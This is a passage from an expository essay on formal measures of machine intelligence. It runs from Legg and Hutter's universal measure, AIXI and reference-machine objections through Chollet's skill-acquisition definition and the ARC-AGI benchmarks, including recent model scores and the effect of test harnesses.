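Legg and Hutter argued that the choice of machine matters little, because any universal machine can run a program that imitates any other. Switching machines therefore adds at most the length of the imitating program to K, and this length is the same for every object. Mathematicians call this the invariance theorem. A few extra bits hardly matter for an object whose shortest program is a million bits long, but they matter much more in a sum where the shortest programs count most and each extra bit halves a weight. In the example,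 saving nine bits multiplies the third environment's weight by 512, and adding three bits divides the other two weights by eight.

### One environment can fix every score

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that a badly chosen reference machine can make agents' scores depend almost entirely on a single environment. For any environment and any margin of error, however small, there is a reference machine on which every agent's score is within that margin of half its value in that environment.

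On this machine, the one-bit program "1" runs the chosen environment, which therefore has a weight of 1/2. A program for any other environment must begin with a long row of zeros, followed by the program an ordinary machine would need. With ten zeros, every other environment's weight shrinks by a factor of 1,024, and those environments together can add less than 0.001 to an agent's score. The machine is still universal, because it can run everything an ordinary machine can.

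If the chosen environment is chess against a fixed opponent, Deep Blue would score close to 0.5, even though Legg and Hutter placed it near the bottom of their ranking. An agent that could learn anything except chess would score less than 0.001.

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proved that in any single environment without chance events, every agent has a double that earns the same total reward while ignoring all observations and rewards. The double simply repeats the original agent's actions. On a machine that gives one such environment nearly all the weight, a fixed list of moves would therefore score practically the same as a player like Deep Blue that worked them out.

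AIXI can be outscored too, because it is guaranteed the top score only if it and the measure use the same machine. Hibbard describes an environment built from a table of everything AIXI might do in its first steps. The environment gives AIXI no reward at any of those steps and gives a rival the full reward at each one. If most of the reward comes early and the measure's machine gives this environment enough weight, the rival outscores AIXI.

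### The dogmatic prior

Hutter, who co-invented the measure, later helped prove the most damaging results about it. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) looked at what happens when the choice of machine gives AIXI strange beliefs. They define a *universal prior* as any set of weights that gives every computable environment a positive probability, with a total of at most 1, and they found that this condition rules out very little.

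The main construction is the *dogmatic prior*, which can lock AIXI into any computable policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions that a program could follow. For example, if the policy is to always press the left button, the construction uses an environment that behaves just like the ordinary mixture of all computable environments as long as the agent presses left. The first time the agent does anything else, it goes to "hell", where the reward is zero forever.

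If the punishing environment has a weight of 0.5 and the ordinary mixture's weight is reduced to 0.005, every computable environment still has some weight, so the result is a legitimate universal prior. AIXI then starts out about 99% sure that pressing any button other than left leads to hell. The punishing environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations until the agent presses another button, so pressing left never changes AIXI's confidence.

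If AIXI disobeys, it expects a reward of less than 0.01, because it gets a reward only in the other 1% of cases. If it keeps pressing left, it expects whatever that policy earns in the ordinary mixture. AIXI therefore presses left for as long as it expects this to earn more than 0.01. Its calculations are correct at every step, but because it never disobeys, it never learns that disobeying is safe.

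Leike and Hutter give an example in which AIXI earns a reward for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. If the policy in the dogmatic prior gets only every third bit right, AIXI will follow it, even though guessing at random would get half the bits right.

Three results about universal intelligence follow:

- AIXI can score as close as one likes to the lowest possible score. Leike and Hutter choose a policy that does terribly on the ordinary measure, then give AIXI a dogmatic prior that makes it follow that policy.
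- An AIXI with an ordinary prior can also fail if someone changes the measure instead. They put nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores almost 0, while the best agents score almost 1.
- Any computable policy can score almost as high as the best agent on some machine. Even an agent that does nothing can come within a tiny margin of the top.

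In the last result, the idle agent scores close to the maximum because the machine punishes every other policy so heavily that even the best agent can hardly improve on doing nothing. That maximum may be low, so the idle agent does not necessarily earn much reward.

Leike and Hutter also found a machine on which all agents get the same score if only a fixed number of steps count. Each program on this machine begins with a code that flips some of the agent's actions. Every possible pattern of flips has the same weight, so the agent's choice of actions doesn't affect its score.

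Pareto optimality also fails to single out AIXI as the best agent, because Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy can match it in every environment and beat it in at least one. If a rival does better somewhere, the two policies must choose different actions at some point, and some computable environment rewards the original choice and punishes the rival's.

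The choice of machine matters much less for pure prediction, where a bad choice adds only a limited number of errors. This is because a predictor receives the correct answer after every guess, while an agent observes only the consequences of the actions it takes. Extra exploration can correct an agent's bad prior, but it can also do serious harm. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp whose average performance approaches the best possible on any reference machine. To achieve this, it must sometimes take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

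### The no-free-lunch theorem

The bad machines give peculiar environments large weights. Giving every environment the same weight would not solve the problem, because the no-free-lunch theorem would then apply. Edmonds cited this theorem as an objection to the measure. David Wolpert and William Macready proved it for optimization algorithms in 1997.

In a small example, a player sees the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and has to guess the third. If all eight possible sequences are equally likely, any guess is right half the time, whatever the first two bits are. After 00, for instance, the sequence is equally likely to be 000 or 001. A player who always repeats the second bit therefore does no better than one who always guesses its opposite.

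If the two simplest sequences, 000 and 111, count double, the player who guesses that the last bit will repeat is right 60% of the time, and the player who guesses the opposite is right 40% of the time. If 010 and 101 count double instead, these percentages swap.

Hibbard proved a version of the theorem for agents in environments that have a finite number of states and never return to an earlier one. If all environments with the same number of states have equal weight, every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards. This is because for every environment that gives a particular reward in some state, there is another that is identical except that it gives a different reward there. The agent cannot tell the two apart before it reaches that state, and it cannot use what it learns there because the state never recurs. Hibbard argues that the physical universe also never repeats a state,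 because of the second law of thermodynamics.

Under Legg and Hutter's weights, past observations carry information about the future, so an agent that learns from them can beat one that does not. But the weights also favour environments that have short descriptions on the reference machine. This bias is useful if the real world is simple in the same way, but we cannot prove mathematically that it is.

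Knowledge of the actual world may also help an agent more than a general preference for simplicity. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Hibbard points out that some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start with a lot of knowledge about it. For example, nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car driven by AIXI, although Google's self-driving system would do worse than AIXI at tasks unrelated to driving.

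### The weight of simple environments

Alexander has a different objection, which applies even to a sensible reference machine. Almost all environments have a Kolmogorov complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100 bits. An agent could therefore perform superbly in almost all environments and still get a poor score.

Alexander gives the figure of 100 bits as an illustration, without deriving it, and the real cut-off depends on the machine. The general point still holds because, as Hibbard notes, a finite number of environments determine all but a tiny part of the score on any machine. A weaker agent that makes lucky early choices in a few simple environments can therefore gain a lead that a stronger agent cannot make up in difficult ones.

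Hibbard also questions whether Occam's razor belongs in the formula. Preferring short programs makes sense when they are answers, as they are for an agent trying to explain its observations. In the measure, however, the programs are more like exam questions, and longer ones tend to be harder, so perhaps they should count for more. Hibbard kept this argument in the 2009 conference version of the paper although reviewers had discouraged it. The extended version also gives the obvious reply that the weights must eventually approach zero.

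Alexander's own solution compares two agents by an election instead of adding up their rewards. Each environment counts as a vote for whichever agent earns more in it, regardless of the margin. Because there are infinitely many environments, the method needs a rule for which sets of them count as a majority. A free ultrafilter provides a consistent rule that doesn't let any single environment decide the result, but logicians have proved that nobody can write down an explicit example of one. There are also many free ultrafilters, and an agent that wins under one can lose under another, so the method removes the bias towards simple environments but still depends on an arbitrary choice.

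### The search for a natural machine

An obvious objection to all these proofs is that nobody would use such strange reference machines. Legg and Hutter suggested that limiting the complexity of the reference machine might help, for example by picking the universal machine with the fewest internal states. Such a rule stops testers from designing a machine to suit their favourite agent, but it doesn't show that the chosen machine gives the right measure of simplicity.

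Another option is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short programs. But bad machines can come close to meeting this requirement. Leike and Hutter calculated that a machine with a dogmatic prior may need only about ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine, if the threshold for giving up on the policy is an expected reward of 0.001. The length of the program that the ordinary machine needs to imitate the dogmatic one depends mainly on how complicated the ordinary machine and the policy are, and a policy such as always pressing left is very simple. This option also leaves the original problem of deciding which machine to use as the standard.

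The physicist Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine without choosing a standard. He considered moving at random from one universal machine to another, with a better chance of moving to machines that the current one can imitate with a short program. If the proportion of time spent at each machine became stable, the machines visited most often would be those that are easy for other machines to imitate, which would make them good candidates for natural machines. Müller proved in 2010 that no such stable proportions exist. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, and wrote in 2015 that no answer was in sight.

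Hibbard would give up neutrality and define environments in an ordinary programming language with numbers and arithmetic. People describe the physical world largely with numbers, so environments defined by short programs in such a language would resemble it more closely. This is a reasonable way to build a useful test, but the test would measure intelligence only in worlds like this one.

Leike and Hutter accept that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the reference machine. Two researchers who agree on a machine can still use the formula to compare agents, much as they could use any benchmark whose tasks they agreed on. But the measure lacks the absolute scale that was supposed to set it apart from the others.

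### Testing agents on random programs

The proofs concern the worst possible choices of reference machine. To see how the measure behaves on a plain one, Legg and Veness turned it into a practical test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

Legg and Veness could not calculate K for each environment. A search for the shortest program may find one that works while shorter candidates are still running, and no general method can tell whether those candidates will ever stop. They avoided the problem by using the random sampling described earlier.

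Legg and Veness used a programming language called BF, which has only eight symbols. In each cycle, the test gives the program the agent's recent actions and runs it. The program's first output is the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, and the next is the observation. They added an instruction that produces a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. They also limited each program to 1,000 steps per cycle, because a program that never stops is useless in a test. About 90% finished in time. They ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

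They compared six agents:

- Random chooses its actions at random.
- Freq keeps track of the average reward for each action but ignores its observations.
- Q(0) is a basic form of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation.
- Q(λ) also gives credit to actions several steps before a reward.
- HLQ(λ) is similar but adjusts its own learning rate.
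- MC-AIXI is a practical approximation of AIXI that learns to predict its environment and simulates possible futures before it acts.

Legg and Veness tested each agent on 10,000 sampled programs, except for MC-AIXI, which needed too much computation. When the agents had 100,000 cycles in each environment, their scores rose in the order of the list, from Random at zero to MC-AIXI at the top, as Legg and Veness had expected. All the learning agents scored lower when they had less time. MC-AIXI also fell in the ranking, apparently because its complex model of the world takes a long time to learn. Giving it more simulations per decision consistently raised its score, while letting it consider more of its history seemed to stop helping after a certain point.

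They then changed the machine, using tapes with 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of 5, making the observations longer, and swapping the order of observation and reward. They also raised the limit on computation and tried discounting later rewards. Larger sets of actions and observations slowed all the agents down, but the results were otherwise much the same.

This is some evidence that an ordinary machine gives sensible results, but all these machines were versions of BF. Legg and Veness note that a list-based language such as Lisp would favour environments with list-like structure, and a logic-based one such as Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. They tested neither, and they call the dependence on the reference machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure. The choice of agents also made agreement more likely, because all of them except Random were general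 learners and most were refinements of one another. The toy ranking reversed because one agent was a specialist, and the trial included no specialist like Deep Blue.

The AIQ trial also bears on Alexander's objection, because it shows that an environment can fall within his 100 bits and still be far from simple to a person. In a sample of 200,000 BF programs, almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer, and programs with under five symbols did not produce very interesting environments. But a significant share of the sample had twenty or more symbols, and by about thirty symbols, or roughly 100 bits, many environments looked incomprehensible to Legg and Veness.

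Legg and Veness also suggest that an agent as powerful as AIXI would do well on any machine if it could practise on sample environments first. Practice would help if AIXI's usual first move leads to hell, since it would soon learn to start differently. It would not help an AIXI with a dogmatic prior, which would stick to its policy during practice too, unless its expected reward fell almost to zero.

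### People against a simple algorithm

The AIQ trial had no human participants, but José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had proposed a test for people, animals and machines in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010). They called it an *anytime* test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. It is meant to suit very slow and very fast subjects, and very dull and very clever ones. Like AIQ, it samples environments at random. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also introduced the idea of designing the environments so that random behaviour scores zero.

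In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, gave people and an algorithm a much simpler interactive test. According to Legg and Veness, each environment had three, six or nine states, and random rules determined how actions led from one state to another. The rewarding and punishing states changed over time along a fixed random path. The experimenters estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with the common program gzip. People did no better than the algorithm, a simple version of Q-learning that stores its estimates in a table.

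Legg and Hutter had wondered how people would compare with learning algorithms in arbitrary environments, and this is one of the few experiments to address the question. It shows that a test can remove the advantages of human experience and, with them, most of the difference between a person and a very simple program. It doesn't show that people and Q-learning are equally intelligent on the universal measure. The environments came from a narrow family, not from random programs, and Legg and Veness suspect that the environments' simple random structure suited the algorithm better than it suited people. Knowledge of objects, places or other people is little help in keeping track of arbitrary transitions between nine states.

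### Complexity tests for language models

Language models have revived interest in tests based on Kolmogorov complexity. In these tests, a model usually has to find the pattern in a sequence, an idea that goes back at least to the C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998. They rated its sequences by searching for the shortest program that produced each one. Legg and Veness report that rating a single 15-symbol program this way meant running more than two trillion programs. They also object that sequence prediction covers only part of intelligence, because it never requires the subject to explore.

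In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write the shortest program they could find that outputs a given sequence of numbers. A program earns credit for compression only if it reproduces the sequence exactly. No correct program can be shorter than the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, but nobody knows whether a given program is the shortest, so in principle there is always room to improve.

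One example is a sequence of 74 numbers that would take 592 bits to store directly. Gzip cannot shorten it, because it compresses repetition and most of the numbers do not repeat. But much of the sequence consists of regular series, such as counting from 110 in threes. A program that lists the irregular part and generates the rest takes 320 bits.

Yoran and colleagues had language models write programs to reproduce Wikipedia text, recorded speech, human DNA and artificial sequences generated by random programs. Llama-3.1-405B's programs failed to reproduce the natural sequences 78% of the time, and GPT-4o's failed 40% of the time. On the artificial sequences, Llama failed about 66% of the time. The paper gives GPT-4o's failure rate there as 45% in one place and 55% in another. Some programs were too simple to produce the sequence, and others repeated it in a needlessly complicated way.

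These models date from 2024, so their failure rates don't show what current models can do. Another finding will probably stay relevant longer. Yoran and colleagues trained much smaller models, with 1.5 billion parameters, on a million artificial sequences and the programs that produce them. The small models beat the large ones by more than 40% on new artificial sequences but did poorly on real data. A high score on random programs may therefore not carry over to real data, which is a problem for any test that relies on such programs.

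The choice of language also affected the results here. In the example with 74 numbers, the instruction to count in threes takes only 24 bits because the researchers' language has a built-in command for counting. Yoran and colleagues found that the way programs were encoded had an important effect on how much compression a model achieved.

A second test, SuperARC, comes from a team led by Hector Zenil. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes tasks in which a model has to continue or generate short sequences and work out what process produced them. The team designed them to measure intelligence without relying on human language or human answers. It tested versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta's models. Most produced nothing better than "print" solutions, programs that write out the sequence they were given.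 Newer versions sometimes did worse than older ones, and the team saw no clear progress towards AGI or superintelligence.

That conclusion covers only models available by April 2025, and it depends on accepting that intelligence consists of finding short programs. The team also has a stake in the comparison, because it argues for combining machine learning with symbolic reasoning as an alternative to pure language models.

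Short sequences also pose a technical difficulty. The shortest program for a short sequence is sometimes one that prints it directly, because the instructions for anything cleverer take up more room than they save. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes another way to estimate complexity, the Coding Theorem Method. Researchers run many small programs, count how often each output appears, and treat the frequent outputs as simple. The counts depend on which programs they run, and for short sequences a different choice can change which ones count as simple.

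## Experiments on learning unfamiliar problems

Practice made Yoran and colleagues' small models good at one kind of pattern without making them better at finding patterns in general. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, argued that most AI testing overlooks this difference. A score on a known task shows how skilled a system is, but it reveals little about the system's intelligence unless we also know what the system started with and how much it practised. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and designed a set of puzzles to do this.

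### How to buy skill

Developers can "buy" as much skill as they like, in Chollet's phrase, by building knowledge of the task into a system, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by giving it more training data. As an example of the second method, Chollet describes a program that stores game situations together with good moves and responds to a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. Given enough recorded play, this program could master any video game, but it would be useless at anything that didn't closely resemble its records.

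His real example is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found, within days, reliable ways to beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Skill is much better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with abilities that could also have been used to learn many other things. Deep Blue's chess shows only that its engineers had such abilities. Chollet therefore attributes intelligence to the process that produces skills. He regards the finished chess program as a product of that process, no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

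### The parts of the definition

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires skills, given four things:

- The *scope* is the set of tasks that count. The tester chooses it and decides how much each task is worth.
- *Priors* are what the system already knows about a task before training. Chollet measures them as the fraction of the shortest good solution that the untrained system already supplies. Knowledge that has no bearing on the task hardly counts.
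- *Experience* is the relevant new information the system receives during training. Once a system has absorbed something, further repetition costs it nothing. A slow learner that needs to see the same thing ten times uses up more experience.
- *Generalization difficulty* is how far the test departs from the practice. It is the fraction of the shortest good solution that the system cannot get from its priors or from the simplest program that fits the practice examples.

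Chollet illustrates the last of these with points on a line. Suppose a program must label numbers true or false, and is trained on −0.75, which is false, and 0.15, which is true. One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if above zero". This rule fails if the test includes −0.1 and the correct label is true. A longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one would label −0.1 correctly. Chollet concludes that a system needs more than the shortest summary of past data to prepare for an uncertain future. This conclusion is in tension with the use of Occam's razor in the universal measure but does not refute it, since Legg and Hutter claimed only that simple hypotheses do better on average.

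In simplified form, the formula is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

The full version also averages over the courses of training a system might go through, and those that don't bring it to the required skill add nothing to its score.

Suppose three systems can each win 80% of their games of an unfamiliar card game, which has a value of 1. Two of them start with a tenth of the information in a good solution and have to learn the rest. The third starts with the whole solution programmed in.

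| System | Skill | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Slow learner | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Programmed player | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary benchmark would give all three the same score. Chollet's formula gives the fast learner four times the score of the slow one, whose experience exceeds 1 because it had to see much of the same information repeatedly. The programmed player scores zero because the test contains nothing it has to adapt to.

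Like the universal measure, the formula relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly and its value depends on the choice of reference machine. That choice should matter less here, because the formula takes ratios of program lengths rather than using them as exponents. If a solution is a million bits long, a few extra bits barely change the ratio. A machine built to favour particular tasks could still distort the result.

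Chollet offers the definition as a guide for research and testing, not as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 commentary in dialogue form, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of it. The doubt is reasonable, because a machine with a thousand skills and no capacity to learn another would score close to zero under Chollet's definition, and many people would still want to call it intelligent in some sense.

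### A human range of tasks

Chollet thinks an absolute scale like the universal measure's is conceptually unsound, and he deliberately limits his own measure to tasks that people can do.

Chollet begins by comparing intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so a battery of sports tests would probably reveal a general factor of fitness. But nobody would infer that a fit person could cope with any physical environment, such as the surface of Venus. Chollet argues that the human mind is general in the same limited way. For instance, people are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points, apparently because they can use the visual strategies they use in navigation. They are worse at finding the longest route than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point. They can also solve packing puzzles in two dimensions and,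 with more trouble, in three, but not in four.

Unlike the universal measure, Chollet's also accounts for what a system knew beforehand, by putting priors in the denominator. Since nobody can quantify priors well, he recommends comparing only systems that start with similar ones. When systems are compared with people, these should be the priors people are born with. He takes his list from the theory of Core Knowledge in developmental psychology, according to which infants already expect the world to contain lasting objects and agents with goals, and have a basic sense of number and geometry. A fair test should require no other prior knowledge, not even of language.

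Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that an intelligence which is general "in a limited sense" is not general at all. They object to the word "general" more than to the measure. They too would judge machines by how fast they adapt to new tasks, but would include important tasks that people cannot do.

### The grid puzzles

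Chollet's puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, are now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of grids of coloured cells. In each pair, applying a rule to the first grid produces the second. In one task, a red object moves until it touches a blue one, and in another, the solver completes a symmetrical pattern. The solver then sees a new first grid and must produce the second, including its height and width. An answer with one wrong cell counts as wrong. Every task has its own rule, so memorising the answers to old tasks does not help.

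ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded in 2024 with Mike Knoop, runs the tests and an annual contest. According to its technical report on the 2025 contest, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the human baseline for ARC-AGI-1 came from just two people, who scored 97% and 98%.

Machines did much worse on the puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, reports that their scores stayed below 20% until 2024. The best early programs searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations. In the 2024 contest, a method that continues to train a model on each new task's examples reached 53.5%. That December, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that an early version of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7% within the $10,000 spending limit of ARC Prize's public leaderboard.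 With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%. OpenAI had trained this version on the public practice tasks and later released a different one.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules in one task. More than 400 untrained people tried the tasks, and ARC Prize kept only those that at least two people had solved. People took about five minutes per task on average, compared with 30 seconds on ARC-AGI-1. The released o3 scored 3% in May 2025. By the end of that year, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per task, according to ARC Prize's review of the 2025 contest. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

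Part of this rise may come from training on similar puzzles rather than from a better ability to learn new ones. ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the ones that work, until little in the real test is unfamiliar. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence is some reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as plain numbers and did not mention ARC, yet the model referred to the numbers by the colours that ARC assigns to them. This shows that the model had learned from ARC material, but not how much that helped, since knowing that 3 means green does not solve a new puzzle.

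The contest offers a partial check because entrants never see the test tasks and their programs run offline. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026. Leaked answers are therefore unlikely to explain the rise, but heavy practice on invented puzzles could.

### Games scored by the number of actions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which the player has to discover by trying things. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games avoid words, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games. There are 25 public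 games and 110 hidden ones.

To calibrate the games, ARC Prize brought 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. It paid them at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter with it. The widely repeated statement that humans score 100% is based on this rule. It means that at least two people completed each game, although the average person does not complete them all.

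A player's score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions in the human baseline by the number the AI used, and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25% for the level. Later levels carry more weight, so an AI that matches the baseline on the first three of five levels but completes no more scores 40% for the game. ARC Prize stops a run that uses more than five times the baseline number of actions on a level.

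This is a rough version of the denominator in Chollet's formula. The number of actions stands for experience, and squaring it penalizes blind trial and error. Only actions count, so a model may reason for any length of time between moves.

The score depends on the choice of baseline. The Decoder reported in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* that the baseline at launch was the second-best of the ten players on each game. ARC Prize soon replaced this with roughly the median of the players who had completed the level. Leading models scored below 1% under both rules, with Opus 4.6 highest at 0.5% in the April version of the technical report. But The Decoder warned against comparing such scores with the human 100%, because a person who took twice as many actions as the baseline would score only 25% on the AI scale. OpenAI later estimated from the public game logs that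 the average human tester would have scored 48%.

Progress was slow at first and then very fast.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | | |
| Late 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | | |
| March 2026 | Opus 4.6 | | 0.5% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% | |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
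| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of these figures come from ARC Prize's running list of results, and the ARC-AGI-3 figures for GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 are for Astra, the largest model in each family. The commentator Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6, scored 0.43% in the spring. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were also above 97% on the list. Chollet had expected a leading model to take about a year to reach the top of the scale, but it took about half that time.

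### What the harness changes

GPT-6 Astra has two very different scores because ARC Prize ran it with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model during a test. A language model does not by itself keep anything from one request to the next, so in a game that lasts hundreds of moves, the harness determines what the model sees before each move, including how much of its own earlier thinking.

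OpenAI looked into this after GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its researchers Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and had the model summarise the record when it became too long, a step called compaction. With both changes, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much text.

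OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra support the main point. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Its "provider adapter" adds the company's own tools for keeping reasoning and summarising long records. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at six levels of reasoning effort. At the highest level, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. The well-known 99.9% comes from an intermediate level of effort, but ARC Prize runs each test only once, so differences of a point or two between settings may be due to chance.

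The 99.9% result does depend on the harness, but The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates this. The adapter lets the model remember what it has worked out, which human players could do throughout, and contains no advice about the games. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had to rely on their own notes would probably do badly too.

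Other harnesses do supply a strategy. Before the launch, ARC Prize worked with a team at Duke University that built a harness after studying three of the public games. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, the model scored 0% either way. Some of the intelligence behind the 97.1% score came from the people who wrote the harness. ARC Prize lists scores from such harnesses separately and warns against reading them as progress towards AGI.

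The standard score is still meaningful despite this distinction. ARC Prize argues that only a common, minimal setup allows companies to be compared on equal terms, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under it. Deciding what to write down is also a useful skill, and the 30-point gap for GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that the model could still improve at it. The adapter result is a better measure of how well the system that customers use can learn a new game.

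Researchers also disagree about whether the format puts models at a disadvantage. People see a coloured picture, while models in these tests read the grid as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines scores on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation had ruled this out in its technical report, citing the Duke result, in which Opus 4.6 solved a game through the same text format once it had a good strategy. But that was only one game, and the format could still make others harder.

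### What a near-perfect score shows

With the adapter and at the highest level of effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline leaves out people who gave up on a level, so Astra was more efficient than the typical successful player. ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to fail to learn how a game works or to learn it and then play about as efficiently as a person. It had expected machines to keep needing far more exploration than people, even when they won. Astra kept notes in a compact shorthand of its own, recording where objects were, what each control did and which steps remained.

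By the test's standard, Astra learned unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as people. OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive soon said that AGI had arrived, and the AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), lists the ARC scores among the evidence. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

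To some this looks like moving the goalposts. Chollet's 2019 paper quotes a complaint by Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, that whenever a machine learned to do something clever, critics would say "that's not thinking". ARC Prize had exposed itself to the same complaint. In April 2026 Semafor reported the foundation's claim that the new test would give warning when true AGI arrived. Five months later a model had an almost perfect score on the test, and the foundation was asking for more evidence.

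Chollet replies to McCorduck that the critics were right about chess. No single skill demonstrates intelligence in a machine, because a developer can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Only a test of acquiring skills across a broad range of tasks could demonstrate intelligence. This is a good defence of the verdict on Deep Blue, but it is less help with Astra, because ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to be such a test. Anyone who still denies that Astra has general intelligence has to say either that the range of tasks was too narrow or that the skill came from training data or built-in knowledge after all.

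Both are plausible. Chollet defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games all take place on a small grid with a handful of controls, so they leave out much of what is involved in learning a laboratory technique or a new colleague's habits.

It is harder to tell whether a model's skill comes from prior knowledge or training data instead of an ability to learn. ARC Prize made the hidden games differ from the public ones, and it checks for leaks by comparing scores on the two sets. The comparison is rough, since the public games are described as easier in the launch report but harder in ARC Prize's current testing policy. A more basic problem is that counting actions measures a model's experience within a game but not what it knew beforehand. Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems with more extensive priors than people are born with should not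 take a test of this kind. Every leading language model has learned from a vast amount of text, including a lot about games. Much of that text is irrelevant to these games and would barely count as priors under his formula, but nobody has measured how much is relevant. Adults also bring a lifetime of experience to the test, so their results don't isolate learning within the game either.

Another reply to the charge that Chollet and his colleagues moved the goalposts is that they announced the move in advance. The technical report describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target", to be tracked with new tests as AI systems solve the old ones. On this view, a low score shows that a gap exists, but a high score on the same test would show only that this gap had closed. According to TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of a technology talk show, the field can declare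 AGI when ARC Prize runs out of gaps to test. This position is consistent, and it clears ARC Prize of changing its mind after the fact. But it makes the arrival of AGI depend partly on how ingenious the testers are, and it can't predict when AGI will arrive. It also sets a severe standard, because a machine that learned nearly everything faster than people would still fall short if testers could find one thing that people learned faster.

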